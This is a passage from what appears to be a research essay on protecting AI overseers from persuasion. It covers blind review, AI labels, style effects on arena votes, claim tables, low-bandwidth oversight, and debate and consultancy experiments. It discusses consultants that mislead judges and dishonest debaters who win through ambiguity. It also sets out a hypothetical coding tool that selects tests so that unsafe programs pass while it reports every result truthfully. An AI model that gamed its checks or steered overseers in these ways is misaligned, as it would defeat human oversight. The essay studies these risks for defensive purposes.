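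A second AI system could approve changes to the criteria in seconds, but it may be an unreliable check. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested 14 language models as checkers of feedback that models had written on 366 faulty programs. Most of the checkers recognised at least 96% of the correct feedback, but they typically caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. At that rate, most bad changes to a panel's criteria would get through with official approval, which is the same danger as with a weak devil's advocate. Models might be better or worse at judging criteria than at judging feedback on code, so a panel would have to test a checker with deliberately bad proposals before relying on it.

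A sensible combination is to practise on old cases, log all later changes, and ask for outside approval only when a change would alter the verdict. This limits the approver's work to the changes a persuader would most want. If the approver rejects a change but the overseer still thinks it is right, the panel can ask new judges who haven't read the argument to write their own criteria for the case, without telling them which criterion is disputed. If they independently include that criterion, that is much better evidence for the change than the overseer's conviction. A further risk of writing criteria down is that an AI system with access to them can learn to satisfy their wording.

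## Hiding the source and removing the rhetoric

Even with fixed criteria, an overseer reads the persuader's words and knows who wrote them. A protocol can hide who wrote each argument, rewrite all the arguments in the same style, or reduce each one to a list of claims and the evidence for them. A panel can use any of these methods alone.

| Operation | What it removes | What survives |
|---|---|---|
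| Hiding the source | Name, employer, reputation and track record | Every word of the argument, including clues to who wrote it |
| Standardizing style | Formatting, tone and differences in length | The claims, apart from any that the rewriter cuts for length |
| Reducing to claims and evidence | Stories, emphasis, flattery and the reasoning that connects the claims | The persuader's choice of which facts to mention |

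### Blind review

Delphi hides panelists' names from one another, but the best evidence on hiding the source from a judge comes from scientific peer review. Reviewers know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two at a computer science conference. Each of 500 papers was assigned to two reviewers who could see the authors' names and employers and two who could not.

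The blind reviewers' scores served as a measure of quality. Among papers with equal scores, the odds that a reviewer who saw the names would recommend a paper were 1.63 times as high if it had a famous author, 1.58 times as high if it came from a top university, and 2.10 times as high if it came from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo or Facebook. For a paper that would otherwise have a 30% chance of being recommended, these increases raise the chance to about 41%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

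The experiment stopped before the conference made its decisions, so it produced no acceptance rates. The true bias may also be smaller than these figures suggest. Two blind reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only 0.38, so papers by famous authors may have been better in ways the blind reviewers missed.

*Nobel and novice* (Huber, Inoua and colleagues, 2022) avoided this problem by using a single manuscript by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, a little-known researcher at the same institute. Both also worked on the study. A journal editor sent reviewers the manuscript with only Smith's name on it, only Inoua's, or neither. The table covers the 313 reviewers who had agreed to review the manuscript before seeing any name.

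| Recommendation | Smith named | No name | Inoua named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | 23% | 48% | 65% |
| Major revision | 19% | 28% | 25% |
| Minor revision | 38% | 22% | 8% |
| Accept | 21% | 2% | 2% |

The name also affected how reviewers rated the content. Those who saw Smith's name agreed more strongly that the data supported the conclusions. The manuscript's quality can't explain the differences between the three groups, because they all reviewed the same manuscript. But nobody knows how good it was, so the blind reviewers were not necessarily the most accurate.

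Hiding names made less difference when reviewers could choose what to review. Reviewers who accepted after seeing Inoua's name in the invitation were more lenient, and their verdicts were not clearly harsher than those of reviewers who never saw a name.

Removing a name doesn't always hide the author. Tomkins and colleagues describe software that matched anonymous papers to their authors with 40% to 50% accuracy, and with 80% accuracy for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. AI systems also have recognizable styles, which include how often they use bold text. Hiding which system wrote an argument may therefore require standardizing the argument's style.

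### Labels on AI text

Several laws and bills do the opposite and require labels on AI-written text. Experiments with such labels show whether it matters that people know an argument comes from an AI system.

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points out of 100. Support rose by about one point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could easily be chance, and the AI label made almost no difference compared with no label. Of the participants who saw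 the AI label, 94.6% believed it, so they hadn't overlooked it.

Labels seem to be no more effective in conversation. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot raised support for a policy by 13.1 points with an AI label and 12.6 points without one. The study reports that disclosing the chatbot's intention to persuade did reduce persuasion. This suggests that a panel should tell overseers both that the system is an AI and what it gains from their approval.

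Stronger warnings don't always work, however. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people who used a sycophantic AI system, one that tells people what they want to hear. More explicit warnings lowered people's opinion of the system's objectivity and quality, but had only a limited effect on whether they followed its advice.

Some earlier experiments found that labels matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from AI rather than a human. Other experiments found almost no penalty. The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. People can rate an argument as unpersuasive and still change their minds after reading it.

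A Nobel laureate's name may matter more than an AI label because it carries a reputation, whereas "AI" covers good and bad systems alike. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that the label also matters less because AI messages tend to rely on facts and logic that readers find credible whoever wrote them. Hiding that an AI system wrote an argument therefore probably gives an overseer little protection. Hiding which system wrote it could have a larger effect, but these experiments didn't test that.

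### How style affects votes

People can still respond to style when they don't know the source. On chatbot leaderboards known as arenas, visitors type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government.

They compared the style of the two answers, accounting for which model wrote each one. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning. The same increase in length was associated with 8% higher odds, and in vocabulary variety with 17% higher odds. In an otherwise even contest, these would raise an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 53%, 52% and 54%, respectively.

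Bold text was associated with 16% higher odds of winning when users voted after sending one message, but only 3% higher odds when they had sent more. People who read more may look past the formatting. But users chose whether to continue, so those who did may have differed in other ways.

The evidence on assertiveness is much thinner. Surge AI, a data-labelling company, describes a vote for an answer that claimed a 9-inch round cake pan was the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one. The company thinks the answer won because it looked more confident, but a single vote can't show why the voter chose it.

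### How leaderboards adjust for style

Chatbot Arena, one of the best-known arenas, introduced an adjustment called style control in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, explain how it works. An arena normally gives each model a strength β, chosen so that model A beats model B with probability σ(β_A − β_B), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Style control adds terms for differences in style:

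P(A wins) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁d₁ + γ₂d₂ + …)

Each *d* is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length or the number of headings, and each γ measures how much voters reward that feature. Suppose A wins 60% of its votes against B, so the sum in brackets is 0.41. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of this, the difference in strength is 0.11, and A would win about 53% of votes if the answers were equally long. The calculation can separate length from strength because each model's answers vary in length.

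With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell below most leading models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025) later extended the method to emotional tone. The leaderboard in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) adjusts for length, formatting and loading time. Compar:IA applies style control by default. In its ranking on 27 July 2026, the adjustment moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium 2508 from second to 28th.

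Style control may remove quality along with style, because a longer answer can also be more complete. Zilinskas and colleagues compared Compar:IA's rankings with seven capability tests that don't use votes. The ranking adjusted for formatting agreed slightly less with each test than the raw ranking did, although each difference could be due to chance. In *RSI Arena* (2026), which had only 795 votes, models that wrote longer answers still tended to rank higher after style control. To separate style from quality, researchers would need to change how answers are presented while keeping their content the same.

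A leaderboard can adjust for style because it has thousands of votes. An overseer approving one program makes a single judgment, so the panel has to standardize the style before she reads. It could require plain text without headings or emphasis, and set a word limit. The limit may help most, since AI systems lost their advantage over coached debaters when they were held to the length and speed of human responses.

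A standard style should preserve expressions of doubt. If a rewriter changes "this probably fixes the bug" to "this fixes the bug", the overseer loses information she needs. A better method would be to ask the AI system for a probability and print it in the same form every time.

### Facts without rhetoric

The main limit on removing rhetoric is that facts persuade people too. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with nearly 77,000 participants, in which language models tried to persuade British adults on 707 political issues. The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight instructions in each conversation. Simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.34 points, while telling it to concentrate on facts and evidence moved opinion by 10.60.

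Two techniques from political persuasion did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents an issue in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which draws out the listener's experiences in a sympathetic conversation. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained an estimated 44% of the variation in persuasion.

Accuracy fell as persuasion rose. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims without becoming significantly more persuasive.

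Removing rhetoric takes away stories and moral appeals but leaves the facts, which were the most effective part. Fact-checking would catch false claims, but a persuader with enough true ones could still be very persuasive.

A written list of claims would at least remove the advantage of conversation. GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. Part of that difference may arise because a conversation has room for more claims. The experiments didn't test bare lists of claims, so they can't show how much protection a list would give.

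### An argument as a claim table

Suppose an AI system makes this case for releasing a payments program:

> After months of careful engineering, this program is ready. It passed all 212 automated tests. A security scanner found no critical flaws. It ran for 30 days in a pilot with 400 customers without a single outage. Holding it back now would let those customers down.

A colleague reduces the argument to a claim table and checks each row.

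| Claim | Evidence | Result of check |
|---|---|---|
| The program passed all 212 automated tests | Test log | True |
| The scanner found no critical flaws | Scanner report | True |
| A 30-day pilot with 400 customers had no outages | Server log | True |

The table no longer mentions the careful engineering or the disappointed customers. But it also doesn't show that none of the 212 tests covers refunds, that the scanner found six flaws it rated one level below critical, or that the pilot charged 30 customers twice. Every row is true, yet the overseer sees three reasons to release the program and none to hold it back. The table could even make her less careful, because the emotional appeal in the original might have put her on guard.

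The panel can recover some of the omitted information by asking for the full record behind each row. It could ask which functions have no tests, how many flaws the scanner found at every level, and what complaints the pilot produced. Like criteria, these questions are best written before anyone reads the argument. They won't help with a record the panel doesn't know about, such as an earlier pilot that failed.

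The table also omits the step from the evidence to the conclusion. "These results show that the program is ready" is a claim too, and the weakest one in the argument, so it needs its own row. Splitting an argument into separate claims works badly when each line depends on the lines before it, as in a mathematical proof.

### Low-bandwidth oversight

Low-bandwidth oversight goes further by limiting each overseer to small, restricted messages. The idea comes from work on iterated amplification, a method of training AI systems proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. In this method, a person answers a hard question with help from many AI assistants, each handling part of it. A new assistant then learns to do what the whole group did, and the process repeats.

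Christiano's *Universality and Security Amplification* considers messages that could make an overseer stop cooperating, such as a clever argument for sabotaging the group's work. Showing the same argument to ten copies of the overseer wouldn't help, because all ten would fail in the same way. He proposes splitting each question into pieces too simple to carry such an argument. An overseer might be asked only for the date of an event, without knowing whether the larger question was about the causes of the Great Depression or the effects of the Spanish flu.

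Simple messages are also easier to test. Christiano thinks that dedicated teams could check whether 100 million (10⁸) random messages contain an attack, and he would feel fairly safe relying on that many, but unsafe with 10³⁰. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸ two-word messages and 10³² eight-word messages. These limits are his guesses, not experimental results.

Limiting what each person sees makes the group less competent. If no translator may see a whole sentence, the translation gets worse, and with enough splitting, the group might not include anyone who knows the language. Christiano calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who might be able to do little more than recommend a dictionary. Errors in a computer program could also go unnoticed. If one overseer saw only a function that returns a price in pounds, and another saw only the function that expects that price in pence,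 each function would look correct and neither overseer would notice the mismatch.

Christiano hopes that enough of these overseers working together could still solve hard problems, partly by consulting outside experts. But relying on outside information brings back some of the risk. A series of questions can also lead to harm even if each one is harmless by itself. In his example, the group first asks what the user wants and then which action is best by those values. Both questions seem harmless, but if the first answer is slightly wrong, the group will look for the action that best serves the wrong goal.

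Unlike the reader of a claim table, the overseers in this scheme choose the questions, so they can ask about refunds or failed tests. But someone who sees only a small piece of a problem may not realise that anything is missing.

### Who does the rewriting

Whoever turns an argument into a standard style or a claim table has much the same power as a Delphi facilitator. The persuader shouldn't do it, because that would give it a second chance to choose what to leave out. A simple program that deletes formatting and enforces a word limit has no stake in the outcome, but it can't identify which claims matter. A colleague can identify them, but has to read the original argument and may be persuaded by it. A second AI system is faster, but it may miss the same things as the first or add a slant of its own.

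Even a low error rate per row makes an error likely in a long table. If a rewriter has a 5% chance of losing an important qualification in each row, and the errors are independent, a 40-row table has an 87% chance of containing at least one such error (1 − 0.95⁴⁰).

The panel should keep the original argument so that someone who won't judge the case can compare it with the table. For an important decision, two rewriters could work separately, and the panel could examine the rows where their tables differ. The persuader could also point out claims that the rewriters dropped. None of these checks would reveal facts that the argument left out.

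### What a hidden track record costs

Hiding the source also removes useful information. Suppose system A's programs are correct 95% of the time and system B's 60% of the time. An overseer approves 90% of correct programs and mistakenly approves 40% of faulty ones. If she knows which system wrote a program, she can work out how far to trust her own approval:

- For system A, an approved program is correct with probability 0.855 ÷ 0.875, or about 98%.
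- For system B, the figure is 0.54 ÷ 0.70, or about 77%.
- If half the programs come from each system and she doesn't know which is which, the figure is about 89% for all of them.

If the panel requires 95% certainty before a release, hiding the source would block A's programs as well as B's. The American Economic Association raised a similar concern in 2011 when it announced that it would end double-blind review, saying that the practice gave reviewers less information, for example about authors' conflicts of interest, and that anonymity was hard to maintain.

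But relying on track records puts newcomers at a disadvantage. *Does single blind peer review hinder newcomers?* examined 21,535 articles from 71 computer science conferences. Newcomers to a conference were underrepresented where reviewers could see authors' names, although other differences between the conferences might explain some of this. A new version of an AI system is also a newcomer, because the track record belongs to its predecessor.

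A panel can reduce both problems by revealing the source late. Overseers first judge the argument without knowing who made it and record their verdicts. They are then told the source's record on similar tasks as a plain figure, such as 57 correct out of 60, and record a second verdict. Comparing the two verdicts shows what the track record changed.

The conference that Tomkins and colleagues studied gives some evidence on late disclosure, because the blind reviewers learned the authors' names after entering their scores. They changed 41 scores in the discussion that followed, while reviewers who had known the names all along changed 32, a difference that could be chance. Learning the names late didn't lead to many more revisions, but these reviewers saw only names and employers, not how often the authors had been right.

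## Panels of human judges in AI debate experiments

Most evidence on deliberation rules comes from groups that did not hear arguments from an AI system. The closest available tests of human overseers facing a persuasive AI are experiments on debate, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and consultancy, in which one system argues for a single answer.

Geoffrey Irving and his co-authors proposed debate in 2018, on the premise that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. Julian Michael and colleagues introduced consultancy in 2023 as a comparison. The judge can usually question the consultant. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy resembles ordinary use of AI, where the overseer is often one person deciding whether to accept one model's answer.

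Researchers usually make the consultant argue for the wrong answer half the time. Few people would keep using an assistant that was wrong so often, so consultancy probably looks worse in these experiments than it would in practice. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) treats this forced advocacy as a handicap and compares debate with consultancy on the stronger model's own answers.

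### Debate and consultancy with one judge

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people on ten technical topics, including nuclear fusion, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and the consultant.

1. Each person chose between a true and a false statement about the general topic, such as whether anyone had built aircraft that reliably fly faster than sound. The researchers used these answers to get roughly equal numbers of people with correct and incorrect beliefs, and randomly dropped some responses where one side was too large.
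2. The person then chose between two more specific statements and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. One pair concerned US policy in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States had banned supersonic passenger flights, and the false one was that it had funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable.
3. The person read a debate about the specific statements, with three turns of up to 100 words for each side, or spent three rounds questioning a consultant.
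4. The person answered the specific question again, with a new confidence figure.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.25%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.75%) |
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 | 16 of 39 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 | 18 of 41 |
| Average confidence | 58 → 68 | 57 → 73 |

Debate raised accuracy by a statistically significant 16 points, while consultancy did not raise it. Among people who were right at the start, about one in ten gave up the right answer after a debate, compared with more than four in ten after a consultancy. People who were wrong at the start corrected themselves about as often under either method. Debate therefore seems to have worked mainly by keeping people from abandoning correct answers, perhaps because they could see someone defending those answers.

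The average gain is harder to interpret because the groups started with different scores. The debate group began well below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. For a group of 92, its final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, and the 9-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be due to chance.

The debater on the false side also had a difficult job, because it had to argue throughout as if the false general statement were true. In the aviation debate, it had to deny that reliable supersonic aircraft had ever existed, and its opponent mentioned Concorde in the opening turn. A persuader that could choose its own falsehood would pick one that was harder to refute. It is a little worrying that so many people still chose the wrong statement after reading debates like this.

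Consultancy raised judges' confidence more than debate did, even though their accuracy fell slightly, so a judge's growing certainty is a poor sign that an AI system's argument is sound. Confidence was more informative after debates. Among people who judged a debate alone or before discussing it with others, 61.3% of answers were right. Of the answers given with a confidence of at least 85, 75% were right, but only 27.6% of answers were that confident. An overseer could use confidence to decide which cases need a second look, though a quarter of the most confident answers were still wrong.

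Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same general topic. They were right 58.4% of the time, about as often as people who answered the debated question. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions. The evidence is weak, because this result was not clearly better than guessing either.

### Voting and discussion

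After judging a debate alone, some participants joined a chat room. Each room held two to four participants and a neutral coordinator, who closed the discussion after three to ten minutes. In another version, one person shared the room with two AI models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements. Participants did not have to agree, and each gave a final answer individually.

The researchers studied voting by using the answers people had given after the debates but before any discussion, rather than by running a separate experiment. They put together 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and worked out how each group would have voted.

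| Method | What the percentages count | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among people | 127 individuals | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 105 individuals | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 72 groups | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | The same 72 groups | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Discussion among people did not improve accuracy. Seven of the 127 participants switched to the wrong answer and six switched to the right one. Average confidence still rose from 66 to 71, so a panel that judged the discussion by its members' confidence would have thought it useful. The small gain in accuracy in the rooms with AI models could easily be due to chance.

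Voting appears to do better, with a gain of 19 points, but much of that gain comes from how majorities work. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The majority is therefore more accurate than its members when *p* is over one half and less accurate when *p* is under one half. If debate raises individual accuracy from 47% to 60%, a gain of 13 points, it raises majority accuracy from about 45.5% to 64.8%, a gain of 19 points. In the actual data, 43 of the 216 people in the voting groups changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong, a net gain of 13 points.

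The table's discussion rows also can't be compared directly with its voting rows, because the former count people and the latter count groups. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to take a vote in each room before and after the discussion. The existing results suggest that discussion was unnecessary, but they don't show that replacing it with a vote would improve a panel's decisions.

Weighting votes by confidence lets one very sure judge outvote two hesitant ones. It raised accuracy from 62.5% to 65.3%, a difference of two groups out of 72. Weighting is reasonable when confidence correlates with accuracy, as it did after debates. It could be harmful after a consultancy, because the consultant made people more confident but no more accurate. A persuader that could make even one judge very sure would gain extra weight in the vote.

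These discussions could also achieve little because everyone in a room had read the same debate and, unlike the members of a hidden profile group, had few separate facts to share. The groups in Navajas and colleagues' experiment did gain from talking, but they were estimating numbers, and some members knew more than others. A panel of overseers might get more from a meeting if each member had examined a different part of the evidence.

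### Panels of AI models

Carro and colleagues ran similar tests with AI models as judges, which let them assemble hundreds of panels. They told some models to hold the correct general belief and others the incorrect one, so that each side had a majority in half of the panels. After reading a debate, the models exchanged arguments and gave final answers. Most panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

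In one version, the three judges had to reach a consensus. The majority was right in 49.0% of panels before the discussion, and the agreed answer was right in 44.0%. The researchers counted a panel as wrong if it failed to agree, which happened in 4.1% of cases, and these failures could account for much of the five-point drop. Some of the drop may also be due to forced agreement making the panels less accurate.

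The signs of conformity are clearer. When panels did not need a consensus, judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time and judges in the majority 8.2%. When panels had to reach a consensus, minority judges changed 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%. A minority should give way more often if majorities are usually right, but the researchers had arranged for the majority to hold the false belief half the time. In panels of three that did not need a consensus, minority judges with the correct belief gave up the right answer in 25.8% of cases, while those with the incorrect belief switched to the right answer in 17.7%. That difference was too uncertain to establish that wrong answers were more persuasive.

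Discussion helped only in panels of seven that mixed models and gave each one a different demographic profile. Their accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3%, while in panels of seven identical models it fell slightly, from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed panels also started out more accurate, so their members had more correct answers to pass on. Carro and colleagues can't say whether the gain came from the mix of models or the profiles. Increasing panel size alone, from three judges to seven, did not reliably change final accuracy.

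These results are at best a rough guide to human panels. The models were instructed to hold false beliefs but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons. A model that kept a false belief may only have been following the first part of that instruction.

Even without assigned beliefs, debate did not reliably help single AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Some small models' verdicts depended heavily on the order of the arguments. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first in each round and 42.4% when it came second. With a model like this as judge, running each debate in both orders would identify verdicts that change with the order and should be distrusted.

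### Judges with strong beliefs about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied judgements about COVID-19, a subject on which many people have strong feelings. They selected 34 people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates to serve as judges. The judges decided whether claims such as "Homemade cloth masks are less effective than proper surgical ones" were true. GPT-4o argued over three rounds as debater or consultant, citing sources that the researchers had supplied. The judges could ask it questions.

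Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Judges with mainstream beliefs were 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies. For sceptics the difference was 4.7 points, which could be due to chance. Each judge took part in several sessions, so these results are weaker evidence than if each session had used a different judge.

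The consultancy average hides two large, opposite effects. Rahman and colleagues report results separately by whether the consultant was right and whether it agreed with the judge's first answer. Combining their figures gives the judges' accuracy with correct and with incorrect advice.

| | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Consultant argued for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
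| Consultant argued for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |

The consultant was highly persuasive, and it moved people about as far towards the wrong answer as towards the right one. When it argued for the wrong answer, people with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 were right only 29% of the time, compared with 47% for sceptics. When it argued for the right answer, people with mainstream beliefs were right 86% of the time and sceptics 82%. Sceptics were considerably less likely to be misled and benefited only slightly less from good advice, though it isn't clear from the study whether their scepticism about COVID-19 was the reason.

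People also had a better sense of how sure they should be after debates than after consultancies. Their Brier score, the average squared gap between stated confidence and the result, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25, which is better than people did after consultancies.

Whether debate is better than consultancy depends on how often the consultant would be right in practice. If the consultant is right in a share *p* of cases and people respond as they did here, accuracy after consultancy is 84*p* + 37(1 − *p*) percent. This equals the 70.1% that people achieved after debates when *p* is about 0.70. If the consultant is right more often than that, consultancy would produce more correct answers on average, although judges would still be wrong most of the time when the consultant was wrong.

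### When the AI system is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies with an adviser that was right 75% of the time, slightly above this break-even point. They told participants that it was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The adviser argued for the answer it had chosen itself, an arrangement called open consultancy. A protocol is then worth using only if participants do better with it than the 75% they would score by accepting every answer.

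In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. They recorded a first answer and then chatted with an OpenAI model. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both options, a very short form of debate. The researchers had recorded the model's own answers in advance, and these were right on three of each person's four questions.

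People were right 55% of the time before the chat and 71% after it, but they would have done better to accept the model's answer every time. Those who read both arguments scored 73%, and those who read neither scored 69%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Reading both arguments helped when the model was wrong and didn't clearly reduce accuracy when it was right. A protective rule should have this effect, but Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison.

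They also read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer although the model's recorded answer was wrong. In 20, the model had given the right answer this time. In 40, the person had caught the model contradicting itself, pieced together useful information from its replies, or both. Looking for contradictions is sensible with a model that makes careless mistakes, but it would be much less useful against one whose answers were consistent.

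Participants in the second study had more time and could use other sources. Each of 106 freelancers in the UK worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a first estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then researched online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also received a list from GPT-4 of points to check, with a priority for each. For a question about translating a sentence into Lojban, the list began with the exact meanings of the two verbs that differed between the options.

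| | With guidance | Without guidance |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 73% | 74% |
| First wave (67 people) | 72% | 74% |
| Second wave (39 people) | 75% | 74% |

The guidance did not help overall, and in the first wave people who had it did significantly worse. The disadvantage disappeared in the second wave, when the researchers paid $15 for most correct answers and no longer asked people to use the full 20 minutes. Those changes may have made everyone research more carefully, or the second wave may have been too small to detect the harm.

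A further analysis found that the guidance made people move less towards GPT-4's answer when it was right, but not when it was wrong. The quality of the lists may be partly to blame, since experts thought that only about 40% of the suggested points would help a non-expert. A system that writes the list of checks on its own work is also likely to leave out anything it overlooked in that work.

Both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, arguing that people may have grown more confident each time a source supported any of the model's claims. A wrong answer can contain many true statements, and checking those is easier than finding the false one that matters. Alternatively, ordinary web pages may be misleading too on the questions GPT-4 got wrong.

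Ten other people researched the questions without seeing any AI answer, and they were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than all 106 people in the main study, while two others scored 50% and 58%. This comparison is rough because it includes only ten people, but it suggests that choosing a capable overseer may matter more than anything these protocols added.

In the version of their paper published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues limit their conclusion to the simple protocols and settings they tested. Neither study used a full debate, in which each side could answer the other over several rounds.

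### Conditions the experiments left out

None of these AI systems had been trained against the people judging them. They followed written instructions to be persuasive, and in Carro and colleagues' experiment the debaters did not know what the judge believed. Such training could make debate less protective. The UK's AI Security Institute notes that earlier human studies at OpenAI found ways for a dishonest debater to win, including ambiguous language. More capable consultants are also a danger. Recchia's team describes experiments by Khan and colleagues (2024) in which judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

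The judges were mostly crowd workers and freelancers, who could lose at most a small bonus for a mistake. A security engineer reviewing a program for release would know more and have more to lose. She might be harder to fool, or she might trust a first impression too much. She would also rarely be choosing between two statements of which exactly one is true. The right answer may be one that neither debater has proposed, and a judge who must pick a winner cannot say so.

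The studies also left out most of the rules known from other fields. In all of them, people gave a private first answer, but none had a comparison group that skipped this step, so they can't show whether it protected anyone. Nobody had to set criteria before reading the arguments, fill in a matrix of hypotheses or exchange anonymous written reasons over several rounds. In Rahman and colleagues' study, people knew they were hearing from AI systems, and no version hid this.

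Testing such rules on panels would take far more people than these experiments had. Suppose a majority vote after a debate is right 62.5% of the time, and adding a rule would raise this to 72.5%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement at the usual significance level, researchers would need about 340 panels with the rule and 340 without. With three people per panel, that is just over 2,000 participants, about four times as many as Carro and colleagues had across all their human experiments. Detecting a five-point improvement would take about 8,500 participants.

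## When the persuader knows the rules

An adaptive persuader knows the protocol and chooses its arguments to succeed under it. The AI systems in the debate experiments were not trained to do this. Economists have shown that such a persuader can do surprisingly well even against an ideal judge, who reasons perfectly, ignores flattery and knows that the persuader wants to manipulate her.

### Persuading a perfectly rational judge

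*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge thinks convicting an innocent person is just as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case. He chooses which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witnesses, but the law requires him to report the full outcome truthfully.

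Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone. With a perfect investigation, she convicts 30 out of 100 defendants. The prosecutor can do better than either:

1. He designs an investigation that gives the result "guilty" for all 30 guilty defendants, since missing one would cost him a conviction.
2. He lets it give the same result for some of the 70 innocent defendants. The judge knows how the investigation works, so she convicts on this result only if at least half of the people who get it are guilty. He can therefore include up to 30 innocent people.
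3. The investigation gives a false "guilty" for 30 of the 70 innocent defendants, or 3/7 of them. The judge convicts 60 defendants, half of whom are innocent.

She reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, convicting 30 guilty people and acquitting 40 innocent ones. She would have been right just as often if she had ignored the investigation and acquitted everyone. Only the prosecutor benefits from the evidence, even though he didn't lie and her reasoning was sound.

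An AI coding tool that chooses the tests for its own programs is in a similar position. It could pick tests that every safe program and 3/7 of the unsafe ones pass, then report each result accurately, so a fact-checker would find nothing wrong.

A stricter judge limits the damage. If a share *p* of defendants are guilty and the judge convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least *t*, the prosecutor can obtain convictions in a share *p*/*t* of cases, provided *p* is below *t*. If 30 out of 100 defendants are guilty, a judge who requires 90% certainty would convict about 33, of whom about three would be innocent. Robertson shows that the prosecutor still gains from persuasion when the judge is extremely averse to convicting innocent people, but only if he doesn't underestimate how averse she is.

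The duty to report truthfully helps the prosecutor, because it gives the judge a reason to believe him. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* examines reports that are sometimes genuine and sometimes whatever the sender wants, when the reader can't tell which. In the court example, if the prosecutor could secretly replace more than 3/7 of all results with "guilty", the innocent defendants reported guilty would outnumber the 30 guilty ones, and a judge who knew this would acquit everyone. Real overseers are less careful, as the persuasion experiments showed, so an AI system may still gain by lying to them.

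### A panel that receives private messages

Kamenica and Gentzkow's result does not extend easily to several judges who care about each other's decisions. The arithmetic below is an illustration based on their example, not taken from their paper. Three judges vote by majority, and the prosecutor sends each a separate report. Each judge sees only her own report and votes on it alone.

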